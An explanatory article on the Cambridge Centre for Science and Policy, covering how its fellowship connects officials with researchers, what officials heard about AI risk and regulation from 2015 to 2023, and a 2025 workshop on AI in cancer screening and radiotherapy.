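# The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy and its meetings on artificial intelligence and technology risk

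## What is CSaP, and how do its meetings work?

The Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) is a small unit of the University of Cambridge that arranges meetings between government officials and researchers. Its staff call this knowledge brokering, which means connecting people who need evidence with people who have it. They do almost no research and do not try to write policy. The meetings cover whatever officials have questions about, from food safety to the future of transport. Since at least 2015, some have dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) and the dangers of new technology. Most public information about the meetings comes from CSaP's own annual reports, event pages and short write-ups.

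The university launched CSaP in 2009 to build on an earlier programme of meetings on science and technology. A group of heads of Cambridge colleges had begun holding these meetings in 1998 with permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run government departments. The vice-chancellor had told the heads not to, according to a lecture on CSaP's history (Cleevely, 2018), but they held 16 meetings before the main organiser retired in 2006. CSaP's first director was David Cleevely, who had co-founded several business networks in Cambridge.

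He spent a year looking for a format that worked. By his account, he found it on 18 December 2009 in a conversation with Arnoud de Meyer of the university's Judge Business School. De Meyer had noticed that managers who visited researchers left with useful knowledge and contacts, whereas researchers who carried out a project for a manager simply went back to research. So CSaP piloted a Policy Fellowship that brought officials to researchers, and launched it in 2011, according to the milestones listed in its *Annual Report 2017* (2017). Two years later, it launched a version for the most senior officials, according to its notice *Policy Leaders Fellowship Launched* (2013).

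Rob Doubleday has been executive director since September 2012 (CSaP, *Dr Rob Doubleday*). He still held the post in May 2026, when CSaP's staff list, *Our Team*, had 23 names, including two other directors and two interns. In 2018 Cleevely had counted fewer than seven staff, on a budget of just over £500,000 a year. A management committee led by John Dennis, a chemical engineer, meets once a term and, according to CSaP, reports to the university's Research Policy Committee and to the councils of its schools, which are groupings of faculties. Sharon Peacock, the Master of Churchill College, leads an advisory council, to which CSaP added four new members (CSaP, 2025). Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, a separate department since August 2025, does the research and degree teaching that CSaP does not do.

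### The fellowship, step by step

Officials applying to become Policy Fellows submit a list of questions and the name of a manager who will authorise the fee. The two-year fellowship costs £6,400 plus VAT for people from government, the wider public sector and charities, and £12,800 for people from business. A panel of senior academics and policy professionals elects 36 Fellows a year. Most Fellows are directors or deputy directors in Whitehall departments or hold similar posts elsewhere, but some come from companies. The Fellows elected in the two academic years to 2017 included a senior policy analyst from DeepMind, Google's AI company.

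The Fellow's questions determine who they will meet. In its guidance, CSaP asks for up to six concise questions that research could in principle answer and that are broad enough for people from several disciplines to discuss. A Fellow from business must ask about public policy, not the firm's commercial interests. CSaP's staff then choose the researchers, partly for relevance and partly for variety of outlook, and warn Fellows to expect some surprising choices. Andrew Lightfoot of the Greater Manchester Combined Authority wrote in the 2017 report that he had found it hard to see why he was meeting certain academics, but that these were often the ones he got most from.

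The Fellow then spends five days in Cambridge, usually split over two visits in the first year. Each meeting lasts about an hour, and there are around six a day, so a Fellow can see as many as 30 researchers. The Fellow can ask a researcher to keep something private, or allow it to be shared under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it or who was there. Afterwards the Fellow writes a one-page summary of the visit. CSaP requires no other written output, so its core activity leaves very little public record. Outsiders can read lists of themes and Fellows' testimonials, but hardly anything about what a particular researcher told an official.

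For the rest of the two years, Fellows can return for a sixth day of meetings, propose workshops, attend seminars and invite researchers to speak in their departments. CSaP's staff hold two review meetings with each Fellow and collect feedback on the conversations. CSaP uses this feedback, among other things, to identify issues that deserve their own workshop. At the end of the two years, the most active Fellows become Continuing Fellows and the others join an alumni network.

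Cleevely justified the scheme with network theory. In a population of groups whose members mostly know one another, a single random link between two groups sharply cuts the number of steps between any two people. An official who has met 30 researchers is therefore probably only a step or two from whichever expert they need next. Because nobody can predict that need, Cleevely thought it a mistake to judge the scheme only by immediate results. A third of Fellows reported a direct effect on policymaking, and he expected the share to rise. The argument is plausible, but it makes the scheme hard to test, because a contact that has produced nothing so far may still prove useful later.

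### How large the programme is

By 2017 nearly 300 Fellows had brought more than 2,800 questions to Cambridge. The table compares CSaP's running totals from that year with those in its *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) and on its homepage, *Improving public policy through the more effective use of evidence and expertise*, in April 2026.

| Running total since 2011 | Fellows | Researchers and other experts | One-to-one meetings |
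|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | nearly 300 | more than 1,400 | over 7,800 |
| 2020–21 | more than 460 | more than 1,700 | over 10,900 |
| April 2026 | 670 | 2,600 | 15,000 |

These are CSaP's own counts, and they do not always match. The 2026 figure for Fellows covers people who have completed the programme, while the 2020–21 figure includes current Fellows and alumni. In August 2026, CSaP's description of the programme, *Policy Fellows*, still gave more than 500 Fellows and 1,800 experts, which appear to be older totals.

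The number of meetings about AI is harder to establish. The 2017 report lists AI and machine learning among the themes of Fellows' questions that year, along with national security, energy and climate change, but gives no count. The 2020–21 report has a chart of meetings by the researcher's department. Of a little under 500 meetings, Fellows had 39 with people in politics and international studies, 25 with people in computer science, and four with people in existential risk, the study of threats that could end or cripple human civilisation. The chart is only a rough guide to how often AI came up, because not every computer scientist works on it and a lawyer or philosopher may discuss it too. It does suggest that catastrophic risk took up a very small part of the programme that year.

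### Workshops, roundtables and lectures

Besides the one-to-one meetings CSaP holds group events, with 1,861 participants in 2017. The formats differ a good deal in who hears what.

A Policy Workshop is a closed meeting at which officials and researchers work through one policy question. CSaP held 14 in 2017, with 281 participants, or about 20 people each. The question usually comes from someone who has to act on the answer. In September 2017 Julie Pierce, a Policy Fellow at the Food Standards Agency, set the agenda for a workshop on monitoring the food system. Earlier that year, the Government Office for Science and the Department for Transport used a workshop to gather material for a government study of future mobility. Sometimes a researcher seeks the advice, as in June 2017, when Emily Shuckburgh of the British Antarctic Survey convened officials, lawyers and companies to find out which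 questions about climate risk were worth her colleagues' time. CSaP publishes summaries of many workshops, such as the note on its 2025 workshop about AI and cancer, but it applies the Chatham House Rule, so readers usually cannot tell who made an argument or what position they held.

Cleevely had doubts about workshops. He said people ask for them, but they take a lot of time and money, and enthusiasm fades. A monthly series of academic talks at the Treasury had ended after about eight sessions, once everyone interested had been to several. His successors have still held more workshops, including 26 in 2020–21.

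The Policy Leaders roundtable is for a much smaller and more senior group. Members join by invitation and include permanent secretaries, directors general (the grade just below) and chief executives of public bodies. CSaP's *What is the Policy Leaders Fellowship?* listed nine current members in November 2026. They meet in Cambridge once a term. They have individual meetings earlier in the day, then a joint discussion with researchers from about four o'clock, followed by dinner. Cleevely said the Fellows choose the topic. AI is one of many topics. In 2020–21 they discussed genomic engineering, then science, evidence and truth, then childhood learning. CSaP's annual reports give at most a page or so to a roundtable. The account of one on social cohesion in February 2017 lists the departments and universities present and the main points, without attributing the points to anyone.

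CSaP and its partners also invite speakers to give public lectures and seminars. The ten held in 2017 had 808 participants in total, roughly four times as many per event as the workshops. Speakers talk on the record, so reports can name them and set out their arguments. Outsiders therefore know more about what CSaP's guests say in public than about what officials ask them in private. In one of the 2017 lectures, Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the innovation charity Nesta, discussed the risk that machine intelligence would outpace the social intelligence of the institutions people depend on.

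### The roundtable of 10 March 2023

One roundtable was wholly about AI. The programme, CSaP's *31st Policy Leaders Fellowship Roundtable*, gives its theme as "How should government respond to advances in AI technologies?" Susan Acland-Hood, permanent secretary at the Department for Education, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, helped choose the theme. It was prompted by the previous year's rapid progress in large language models, the systems that chatbots use to analyse and generate text.

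The day began with lunch at Sidney Sussex College, where the psychologist Zoe Kourtzi was to speak about AI for brain and mental health. The roundtable ran from 16:00 to 18:30 in the Master's Lodge at Trinity College, followed by dinner. Sally Davies, a former chief medical officer for England who was Master of Trinity at the time, chaired it. (She left the mastership in 2026 but still chairs the fellowship, according to her CSaP profile, *Professor Dame Sally Davies*.) The five speakers were Lawrence, Jeff Dalton from Glasgow, Samuel Kaski from Manchester and Aalto University in Helsinki, Maria Liakata from Queen Mary University of London, and Peter Ochieng from Cambridge. All were university researchers, and Lawrence and Ochieng held posts that bear DeepMind's name.

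CSaP expected 14 Policy Leaders Fellows. Besides Acland-Hood, they included the second permanent secretaries of the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, directors general from the Cabinet Office, the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, the head of an Irish government department and the chief executive of Birmingham City Council. The Ministry of Defence's second permanent secretary was due to leave at two o'clock, before the main discussion.

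The programme listed three groups of questions for them. The first covered what recent advances in the technology showed, which limitations researchers were close to fixing, and where more progress might come soon. The second covered what government would need in order to benefit, including infrastructure and changes in culture and organisation. The third covered whether officials could use the new tools in making policy, and whether existing AI and data policy was strong enough to cope with more capable systems. That last question could have led to a discussion of danger, but none of the questions mentions catastrophe or loss of control, and no speaker came from either of the Cambridge centres that study AI's long-term risks. The programme is good evidence of what senior officials wanted to discuss in early 2023, but CSaP wrote it beforehand, so it doesn't show what anyone told them.

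### CSER and CFI

The older of those two centres is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and philosopher Huw Price founded it in 2012, and its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. They study threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, including engineered diseases, environmental breakdown and AI. CSER uses the term "extreme technological risk" for the chance that a powerful technology causes a global catastrophe. It seeks out officials because it aims, according to its *About us* page, to reduce these risks as well as study them. It says there that it works out preventive measures with academics, industry and policymakers, and that governments in Europe, Asia and America have asked for its expertise. The page names no funders. In its 2017 report, CSaP thanks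 two CSER researchers, Shahar Avin and Simon Beard, among the several hundred people who met visiting Fellows or helped with CSaP's activities that year.

CSER in turn launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which opened in October 2016 with Price as academic director. CFI has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, and its core funding was a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It studies only AI, covering both the opportunities and the dangers. Its early projects ranged from reliably aligning AI systems with human values to the effects of AI on democracy. In *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, Price described the mission as building a community of researchers with strong links to technologists and the policy world, so that people make the best of AI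 over the coming decades. CSaP already offered such a link, and its Continuing Fellows were holding discussions with CFI in 2016–17. CSER and CFI have both been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023.

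## What were officials told about advanced AI and extreme risks?

### March 2015: the Policy Leaders meeting

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, spoke about AI to the Policy Leaders Fellows at their seventh meeting in early March 2015, before CSER's first postdoctoral researchers had started work. The other speaker was Christopher Bishop, a distinguished scientist at Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. Rex (2015), in *The opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence*, summarised both talks for CSaP, where he was policy and communications officer. He did not name the officials or record their questions, saying only that a lively debate followed.

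Bishop described AI as machines that capture some of the brain's capabilities, and divided it into weak and strong. Weak AI does only one job, though perhaps far better than a person. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programmers have to code such a machine by hand for its task. Strong AI, which Bishop called the goal of current research, would learn by building models from data and then apply them. In theory, it could match or surpass the brain. He then went through the field's history, starting with perceptrons, the simple artificial neural networks that Frank Rosenblatt devised in the 1950s. He finished with a live demonstration of a program that recommended films based on the user's earlier choices.

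That program does not fit Bishop's division very well, because it learned from data, like his strong AI, but could do only one job, like his weak AI. Researchers now usually treat learning and breadth of ability as separate properties. Machine learning is a way of giving a system its abilities, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. An official who confused the two could have concluded either that a program for recommending films was human-level AI or that learning machines were still a long way off.

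Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed consequences for jobs, economic inequality, privacy and the law, and then turned to the worst cases. He argued that even if these were improbable, their impact would be so great that people should give them some thought. This is an argument from expected value, which multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that kills a billion people has the same expected toll as a disaster that is certain to kill a million. But nobody had a reliable probability for the worst cases, so the argument is a good reason to investigate the danger but not enough to determine how much to spend on preventing it.

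Ó hÉigeartaigh also cited a recent example of automated systems going wrong, the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse, which he took to show how hard it is to design algorithms that behave as expected in all circumstances. He wanted researchers to work on transparent, verifiable and predictable systems, with safeguards so that a system would "fail gracefully", or do little damage when it went wrong. Users would also have to understand the system's limitations.

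But he advised the officials not to plan regulation of very strong AI. In his view, planning to regulate it would be foolish while it was still hypothetical, and having the public debate too early could do damage. This advice is consistent with his role as head of a centre for existential risk, since a government can pay for research into a hazard before anyone knows enough to write rules about it. But the advice, at least as Rex reported it, lacked any explanation of how officials could tell when it was time for rules.

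The two speakers differed over which problem needed attention, but they did not contradict each other. Bishop was interested in how to make machines learn as well as the brain does, and Ó hÉigeartaigh in how to make sure such machines behaved well.

### 2018: machine autonomy and computer security

In spring 2018 Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, spoke to a less senior audience of Policy Fellows and early-career researchers. According to *Artificial intelligence* (Brooks, 2018), he said that existing law and policy might not cover the issues AI was raising. He picked out data security, data privacy and "acceptable autonomy", by which he meant the decisions a machine may make instead of a person.

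Officials already knew much about security and privacy because the European Union's new data protection law was due to take effect that May. Acceptable autonomy is closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's concerns but narrower, since it rests on the assumption that people will choose which decisions to hand over and can take them back. Researchers who study extreme risks from AI worry mostly about cases where that assumption fails, and Brooks's short account does not cover them.

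Two people from outside the university responded. Imogen Parker of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, said AI might benefit some people and harm others. She wanted a well-informed public conversation and laws that kept pace with the technology. Brittany Smith, a policy analyst at DeepMind, thought AI would probably have more benefits than people recognised. Someone also suggested that AI companies would have to answer to the public rather than to their shareholders. Brooks did not record who suggested this or whether Smith replied.

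That November, CSaP's Continuing Fellows met at the Royal Society in London, where one speaker, the Cambridge computer scientist Simon Moore, did argue for regulation. He said that some of the technology needed to resist attacks such as WannaCry, which hit the National Health Service in 2017, already existed but was hard to get out of universities and into products. More secure products often cost more, and the supply chain gives buyers little chance to choose them. Moore therefore wanted standards and a regulatory framework that would push manufacturers into using the technology (Van Hove, 2018, *The security and ethical governance of new technologies*).

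Marcus Tomalin, another Cambridge researcher, spoke at the same meeting about systems such as Alexa, Siri and Google Translate, which produce language without accounting for its ethics. He proposed that they put a buffer in front of potentially harmful language instead of censoring it, so that users could decide whether to see it. The write-up, unlike most, includes the audience's questions. Attendees asked how this related to fact-checking and whether people could abuse the power to make such adjustments. They also raised the need to teach ethics in computing courses, as medical schools do. These were sensible questions about who controls a language system, but they didn't concern catastrophic risk.

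### Summer 2019: emerging technologies and Salisbury

CSaP held at least three relevant meetings within six weeks in 2019. Rob Doubleday chaired the first, a roundtable on 21 May for Cabinet Office officials preparing for that summer's G7 and G20 summits. Parrish (2019) wrote in *Policy Roundtable on Emerging Technologies* that the officials were keen to learn what the UK's "crown jewels" in digital technology were, and how policy could support them while protecting citizens' privacy and security. The group discussed AI and biotechnology, which change too fast for traditional regulation to keep up. It also discussed online harm, the role of private companies, jobs, and access to technology for countries outside the G20.

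They also discussed convergence, where two technologies combine, as when biologists use AI. This is difficult for governments because a law written for one technology may not cover what it can do when combined with another. Parrish noted a need for "smart legislation" to deal with present and future combinations, but she gave no example of a dangerous one and did not attribute any argument to a speaker. She listed the results as better understanding and some ideas for officials to take into later discussions.

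According to CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report*, Catherine Rhodes, who had become the centre's executive director in April, and Sam Weiss Evans, a visiting researcher, attended the meeting. Much of their work that year was on biosecurity, the prevention of harm from dangerous organisms, so it seems likely that CSER contributed more on biology than on AI. CSER also described the meeting differently, as one about technologies that need global coordination. The two aims conflict somewhat, because a government that wants to promote its own leading firms has a reason to be wary of international rules that might slow them down.

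On 19 June, Rhodes took part in another closed meeting, about the risks that emerging technologies pose to national security. CSaP ran it with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. CSER gave no further details.

A week later, CSER organised and sponsored a panel called "Extreme Risks" at CSaP's annual conference in London. The reported discussion was about the 2018 Salisbury poisoning rather than AI. Attackers had used the nerve agent Novichok against a former Russian spy, which Georgina Collins of the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) called a low-probability, high-risk event. Parrish (2019) recounted in *Extreme Risks* that the number of contaminated sites rose quickly to 12 while officials knew little about the chemical. They could not consult their usual outside experts on decontamination because of the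 geopolitics, and the military did the work.

A speaker from the Government Office for Science described how the government organises such a response. A scientific group, SAGE, advises the government's emergency committee, and departments rehearse worst cases. She also said that departments work to different timetables and that urgent business competes with long-term planning. Dudley Hewlett, a government scientist, compared Salisbury with other chemical, biological and nuclear emergencies, including Chernobyl and the Tokyo sarin attack, and warned that science was no panacea.

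Some of this would carry over to an AI emergency, especially the difficulty of finding advisers on a threat that few people understand. But Salisbury was a local disaster, and a working state could send in soldiers to clean up after it. CSER is concerned with much larger events, after which there might be no working state. Preparing for local disasters is worthwhile, but it isn't enough to prepare for events on that scale.

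Parrish's write-up also omits the contribution of Luke Kemp, a CSER researcher whom CSER's *Audio of CSaP panel event* (2019) lists among the panellists. So AI may have come up even though she did not mention it.

AI came up in that day's keynote, which Cave gave on the idea of intelligence. *Stephen Cave contemplates "Intelligence as Ideology"* (Parrish and McNeil, 2019) reports his argument that "doomsday" views of AI stem partly from how people have understood intelligence in the past. Western thinkers since Plato have prized intelligence, and later ones treated it as a single measurable quantity and used it to rank people, sometimes in support of eugenics and colonial rule. Presumably anyone who thinks intelligence confers a right to rule will see a cleverer machine as a rival. Cave drew his audience's attention to harms that were already happening, such as biased systems for predicting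 crime or sorting job applications, which fall hardest on people who are already marginalised.

This account is useful for explaining where fear of AI may come from, but a fear with bad origins can still be justified. Whether advanced AI is dangerous depends on what the systems can do and how well people can control them. A government can also act on biased software and catastrophic risk at the same time. Cave spoke to the whole conference, while extreme risks was only one of eight topics for the parallel sessions (CSaP, 2019), so most attendees probably heard more about why people fear AI than about whether that fear is justified.

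### November 2023: the Dowling Fellows' day

The Dowling Fellows, one of CSaP's fellowship groups, met in Cambridge for a day on AI when ChatGPT was a year old and the UK had just hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. By then the officials were talking about risk themselves. McAlary (2023), in *Impacts of AI on science and policy*, reported that one participant compared the mood in government to the aftermath of the Brexit vote, when everybody knew enormous changes were coming but not where they would end. Someone divided the risks into those AI would make much worse, such as fraud, those it would change, such as intellectual property theft, and those nobody could yet identify.

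Two speakers, Sarah Connolly, the director for security and online harms at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Gina Neff, who ran Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, warned more specifically that using AI around elections could damage trust in democracy and government. The group also discussed geopolitics, and heard that China and the United States would not talk about AI. That was a little too pessimistic, since both countries had just signed the summit's joint declaration. McAlary's account of this part ends with a warning against scaremongering, in case it deprived the country of the technology's benefits.

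Steve Young, an emeritus professor of information engineering, then explained where chatbots came from. He had wanted to talk to machines since he was a doctoral student in 1975. Systems built on hand-written rules failed, and engineers found they had to train machines on examples instead. A speech recogniser of the 1990s had an acoustic model, which identified sounds, and a language model, which predicted the next word from at most the previous three. Using more than three was impractical, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words already allows 160 quadrillion four-word sequences, almost none of which appear in any collection of text.

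The leading method at the time was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the product of a chain of unseen states and estimates the probability of each. Neural networks could not match it, but twenty-five years later, with faster computers and far more data, they outperformed every other method. The next breakthrough was the transformer, a design that relates the words of a passage to one another without processing them strictly in order, so it can handle much longer texts.

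Young concluded from this history that progress towards AGI was minimal in scientific terms. He argued that large language models could not encapsulate knowledge or learn from experience, and would not help AI take over the world however big they became. He considered them fantastic tools and thought governments should regulate them as tools, by placing responsibility on the user rather than the provider.

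### Was Young right about general AI?

Many researchers agreed with him about the danger, and some still did later. The University of Bath's *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* (2025) states his view in its title. Other CSaP guests saw the matter differently. Four months earlier, the entrepreneur William Tunstall-Pedoe had told another group of Fellows that language models already had superhuman memory and that companies such as Microsoft saw in them the beginnings of AGI (McAlary and Price, *Unveiling the future of AI*, 2023).

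Young's own talk contained reasons for doubt. Neural networks had lost to a rival method in the 1990s and then beaten it, largely because of more computing power and data. That history is a reason to be cautious about saying what a bigger network will never do. He also said that language models capture the fundamentals of language, including meaning. It is hard to see how a model could capture what words mean without some knowledge of the things they refer to.

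Later evidence counts against his view. In July 2025, less than two years after he spoke, language models from Google DeepMind and from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school pupils. This score was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and required full written proofs, so the models could not simply repeat answers they had seen. A system that can do this must hold a good deal of mathematical knowledge in usable form.

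Learning from experience needs a different test. In *SWE-bench*, Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues (2023) gave language models real problems reported in open-source software, and the best model fixed about 2%. By the end of 2025, the leading models fixed more than 70% of the problems in a version of the test checked by human programmers, though the comparison is rough because that version leaves out badly specified problems. The models could by then also run their code, read the error messages and try again. Young could reply that using results within one project is different from learning from them permanently, as a person does, and that developers have done more to language models since 2023 than make them bigger. Both replies have some merit, but the claim that progress was minimal would still have given an official in 2023 a poor idea of the next two years.

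Neither result shows that AI will take over the world, and Young may still be right that it won't. But he based this on how much the models could not do, which is a much weaker reason now. Anyone defending his conclusion needs a different argument, perhaps about how well people can control these systems.

### Users or developers

Young's answer to the question of whom to regulate does not follow from calling the models tools. Governments regulate both the makers and the users of many tools, including cars and power saws. It would be just as wrong to reject his answer merely because the models turned out to be more capable than he thought.

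There is a fair case for rules aimed at users. The same model can draft a letter of complaint or a fraudulent email, and the company that built it can't foresee every use. Fraud is already illegal regardless of the tool, so rules for users target the harmful act without restricting anyone else.

They work less well when the user has done nothing wrong. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the example of the Flash Crash, in which systems behaved in ways their owners did not intend. Developers have to build in the properties he asked for, such as being verifiable and failing gracefully, because users can hardly add them afterwards. Users can understand a system's limitations only if someone who has tested it explains them. Moore's point about secure computers also applies here. If safety costs more and customers can't easily recognise it, firms have little reason to supply it until a regulator insists.

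Timing is another reason to focus on developers. Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, argue that regulators should start at the stage of ideas and design, where intervention is likely to be most effective. A correction made at that stage reaches every later user. Some researchers would start even earlier, with hardware. The University of Cambridge's *Aim policies at 'hardware' to ensure AI safety, say experts* describes a report which concluded that chips and data centres may be the most effective targets for policies to reduce risk. Data centres are far fewer than users and harder to hide.

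The strongest consideration came from the Dowling Fellows' own discussion. If nobody can yet identify some of the risks, a government can't write rules telling users to avoid them, but it can require developers to test their systems, report what they find and hold back a model that fails. Such duties may burden harmless products and favour large firms that can afford to comply. That is a reason to confine them to the most capable systems, but not much of a reason to leave developers out. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, covers safe development as well as deployment, according to *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), an event page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Young's rule is a reasonable start for deliberate misuse, but for accidents and unknown dangers it puts the duty on the people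 least able to carry it out.

### What the officials asked

CSaP's meetings after 2023 have mostly dealt with narrower dangers. Its 2024 work included a Policy Workshop with CFI on AI-generated disinformation, held to gather ideas for guidelines on the use of AI in political campaigns. Another workshop, for the national security community, examined synthetic environments (computer-simulated worlds) and how people might misuse them by 2030. CSaP's *National security, risk and resilience* describes both workshops without naming the participants. Neubacher's *Disinformation, security and democracy* describes a panel on disinformation at the 2025 annual conference. The AI meetings in CSaP's *Latest news* for March to June that year were about ethics in healthcare and the future of the novel. None of these meetings had extreme AI risk as its stated subject, though CSaP does not publicise every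 meeting it holds.

Officials' own questions are harder to trace than the speakers' arguments. One of the better records is the programme for Ben Henshall, deputy director for data science and AI at Number 10, who visited Cambridge in October 2023, a few weeks before the safety summit. He brought four questions, two of them about using AI in government services and in designing policy. The others were what the "Next Big Thing" after language models would be, and what would have to be true for an AI to be as conscious as an average person. CSaP's *Policy Fellowship for Ben Henshall* shows that he was due to discuss the next big thing with Giulio Corsi of CFI. It does not match the consciousness question to any researcher, and it lists nobody from CSER. Consciousness is also a separate issue from danger, since a system could do great harm without being aware of anything.

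The questions became much more practical between 2015 and 2023. In 2015 the Policy Leaders' theme was the opportunities and risks of AI, which Bishop still had to define for them. In 2019 Cabinet Office officials wanted to know which British strengths to support. By March 2023 CSaP was asking the Policy Leaders how government should respond. The discussion of regulation changed most. Ó hÉigeartaigh had told senior officials in 2015 that it would be foolish to plan rules for very strong AI, but eight years later Young was advising another group on who should have to obey them.

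## What did the meetings say about AI in public services and health?

Ben Henshall's questions from Number 10 were partly about using AI inside government. CSaP has held other meetings on AI in public services, mostly in health, but it published a page or less about nearly all of them. The exception is a Policy Workshop on cancer care, which it ran at Downing College on 8 July 2025.

### The cancer workshop

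CSaP held the workshop with the Mark Foundation Institute for Integrated Cancer Medicine, part of the Cancer Research UK Cambridge Centre, which tries to bring data-heavy research into patients' treatment. The workshop accompanied the institute's 2025 symposium on the governance of AI in healthcare. *The use of AI in cancer care and cancer research* (Groom, 2025), a nine-page summary written for CSaP, names no participants because the discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule.

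The organisers set five questions: where AI could realistically reduce deaths from cancer and improve care; what support and governance the developers of AI tools would need; what infrastructure hospitals would need to test the tools and use them widely; how the tools could meet the needs of patients and clinicians as healthcare moves from paper to computers; and which tools to pilot soon. All five presuppose that AI has a place in cancer care, which is unsurprising because the Cambridge Centre was developing a tool with GE Healthcare to bring each patient's information together.

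The simplest success was OSAIRIS, an open-source program for planning radiotherapy. Before treatment, a clinician has to outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that the beam hits the tumour and spares the organs. OSAIRIS draws these outlines for the clinician to check. NHS trusts were already using it, and Groom reported that it saved clinicians two hours per patient. She did not explain how this was measured, or whether it accounted for the time spent checking. Still, OSAIRIS is a good use of imperfect software, because a clinician can correct a bad outline before treatment.

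Another radiotherapy tool is riskier. A tumour's size and position can change from day to day, so doctors would like a new high-quality CT scan each time, but clinics have few scanners. Researchers are using generative AI to turn poorer images into synthetic high-quality ones. These models sometimes hallucinate, adding structures that were not in the original image. Participants suggested showing clinicians a map of where the model is uncertain. The map would help if it marks the places where the image is wrong, but a clinician with no good scan for comparison will struggle to catch an error it doesn't mark.

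### Why an imperfect model can rule out cancer

The workshop discussed kidney cancer, for which the UK has no screening programme, although it is the country's sixth most common cancer and seldom causes symptoms. In Yorkshire, researchers extended the CT scans in a lung cancer screening programme to cover the kidneys and found a substantial number of abnormalities. But radiologists have to read the extra images, and the UK has too few of them.

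A study of an AI model for this job found that its performance overlapped with that of consultants, with each finding a roughly similar number of tumours that the other had missed. It would be hard to justify replacing a radiologist with the model. But if hospitals used it only to rule out cases when it was very confident, it could halve the number of scans that radiologists had to review. Researchers were preparing a clinical trial to see whether this would make screening cheaper.

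An invented example shows why this can be safe. Suppose 10,000 people have scans and 50 of them have a kidney tumour. A radiologist who reads every scan finds 45 of the tumours. The model alone finds 40 and raises 500 false alarms, so it is too inaccurate to make diagnoses. But it also scores each scan for how likely a tumour is, and the hospital lets it clear only the 5,000 scans with the lowest scores. These are mostly easy cases, and only one contains a tumour. The radiologist reads the other 5,000 scans, which contain 49 tumours, and with the same rate of success finds about 44, roughly one fewer than by reading all 10,000.

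The method works because the model's two possible mistakes have very different consequences. If it fails to clear a healthy scan, a radiologist spends a few minutes on an image they would have read anyway. If it clears a scan with a tumour, nobody looks at the scan again, and because kidney cancer usually causes no symptoms, the patient may not find out they have it until it has spread.

Whether missing one tumour is acceptable depends on how the radiologist uses the time saved. In the example, they could read the scans of another 10,000 people who would otherwise not be screened, and find about 88 tumours instead of 45 for the same amount of work. This is a strong argument for the method where the alternative is no screening, but a weaker one in a programme that already has enough staff.

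It is also hard to prove that a model misses so little. If researchers test it on 50 tumours and it wrongly clears none, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, they would need about 300 tumours with no misses. They would also have to retest the model on other hospitals' scanners, where the same cut-off might clear more tumours.

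### The EDITH breast-screening trial

EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is a much larger test of AI in screening. Nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites will take part, and researchers will try five AI tools on a cloud platform that cost £4 million. The AI never reads a scan alone in EDITH, so the trial compares specialists who use AI with specialists who don't, although Groom described it as a head-to-head comparison between AI tools and specialists.

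The trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives the design. The researchers assign each clinic day at random to one of three methods:

- Two experts read every mammogram (a breast X-ray), as they do now.
- One expert reads it, and the AI then replaces the second expert.
- The AI reads it first. If it finds a low likelihood of cancer, one expert reads the image. If the likelihood is high, two do.

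When the readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, a third expert or a panel decides. With AI triage, an image with a very high score always goes to that expert or panel. EDITH is therefore more cautious than the kidney proposal, in which no human would read the scans the model cleared.

The researchers will count the AI as a meaningful improvement if it helps find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and they will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. With 660,000 women in three groups of about 220,000, that means at least 220 more cancers and at most 440 more recalls in each AI group. A recall can mean anxiety and a little more radiation for a woman who turns out to be healthy, so it makes sense to count recalls as well as cancers.

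Evidence from elsewhere has become more encouraging since the workshop. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, screening with AI caught 81% of cancers, against 74% without it, according to RACGP's *AI-supported breast screening improves cancer detection*. Doctors diagnosed the rest between screening rounds, at rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. False positive rates were almost the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. In *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, O'Hare reported for Imperial College London that AI also detected more cancers, with fewer false positives, in the largest NHS study so far, which covered 175,000 women. Google helped carry out the research.

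EDITH's researchers had planned to enrol the first woman on 1 May 2026, but recruitment did not begin until that November, at Cambridge University Hospitals, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) gives the programme's length as three years, so the main results are unlikely before late 2029. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

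### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer when they should check it. Groom noted in a single line that radiologists, pathologists and junior doctors need training to avoid it. It deserved more attention, because many of the tools at the workshop depend on a human to catch the software's mistakes.

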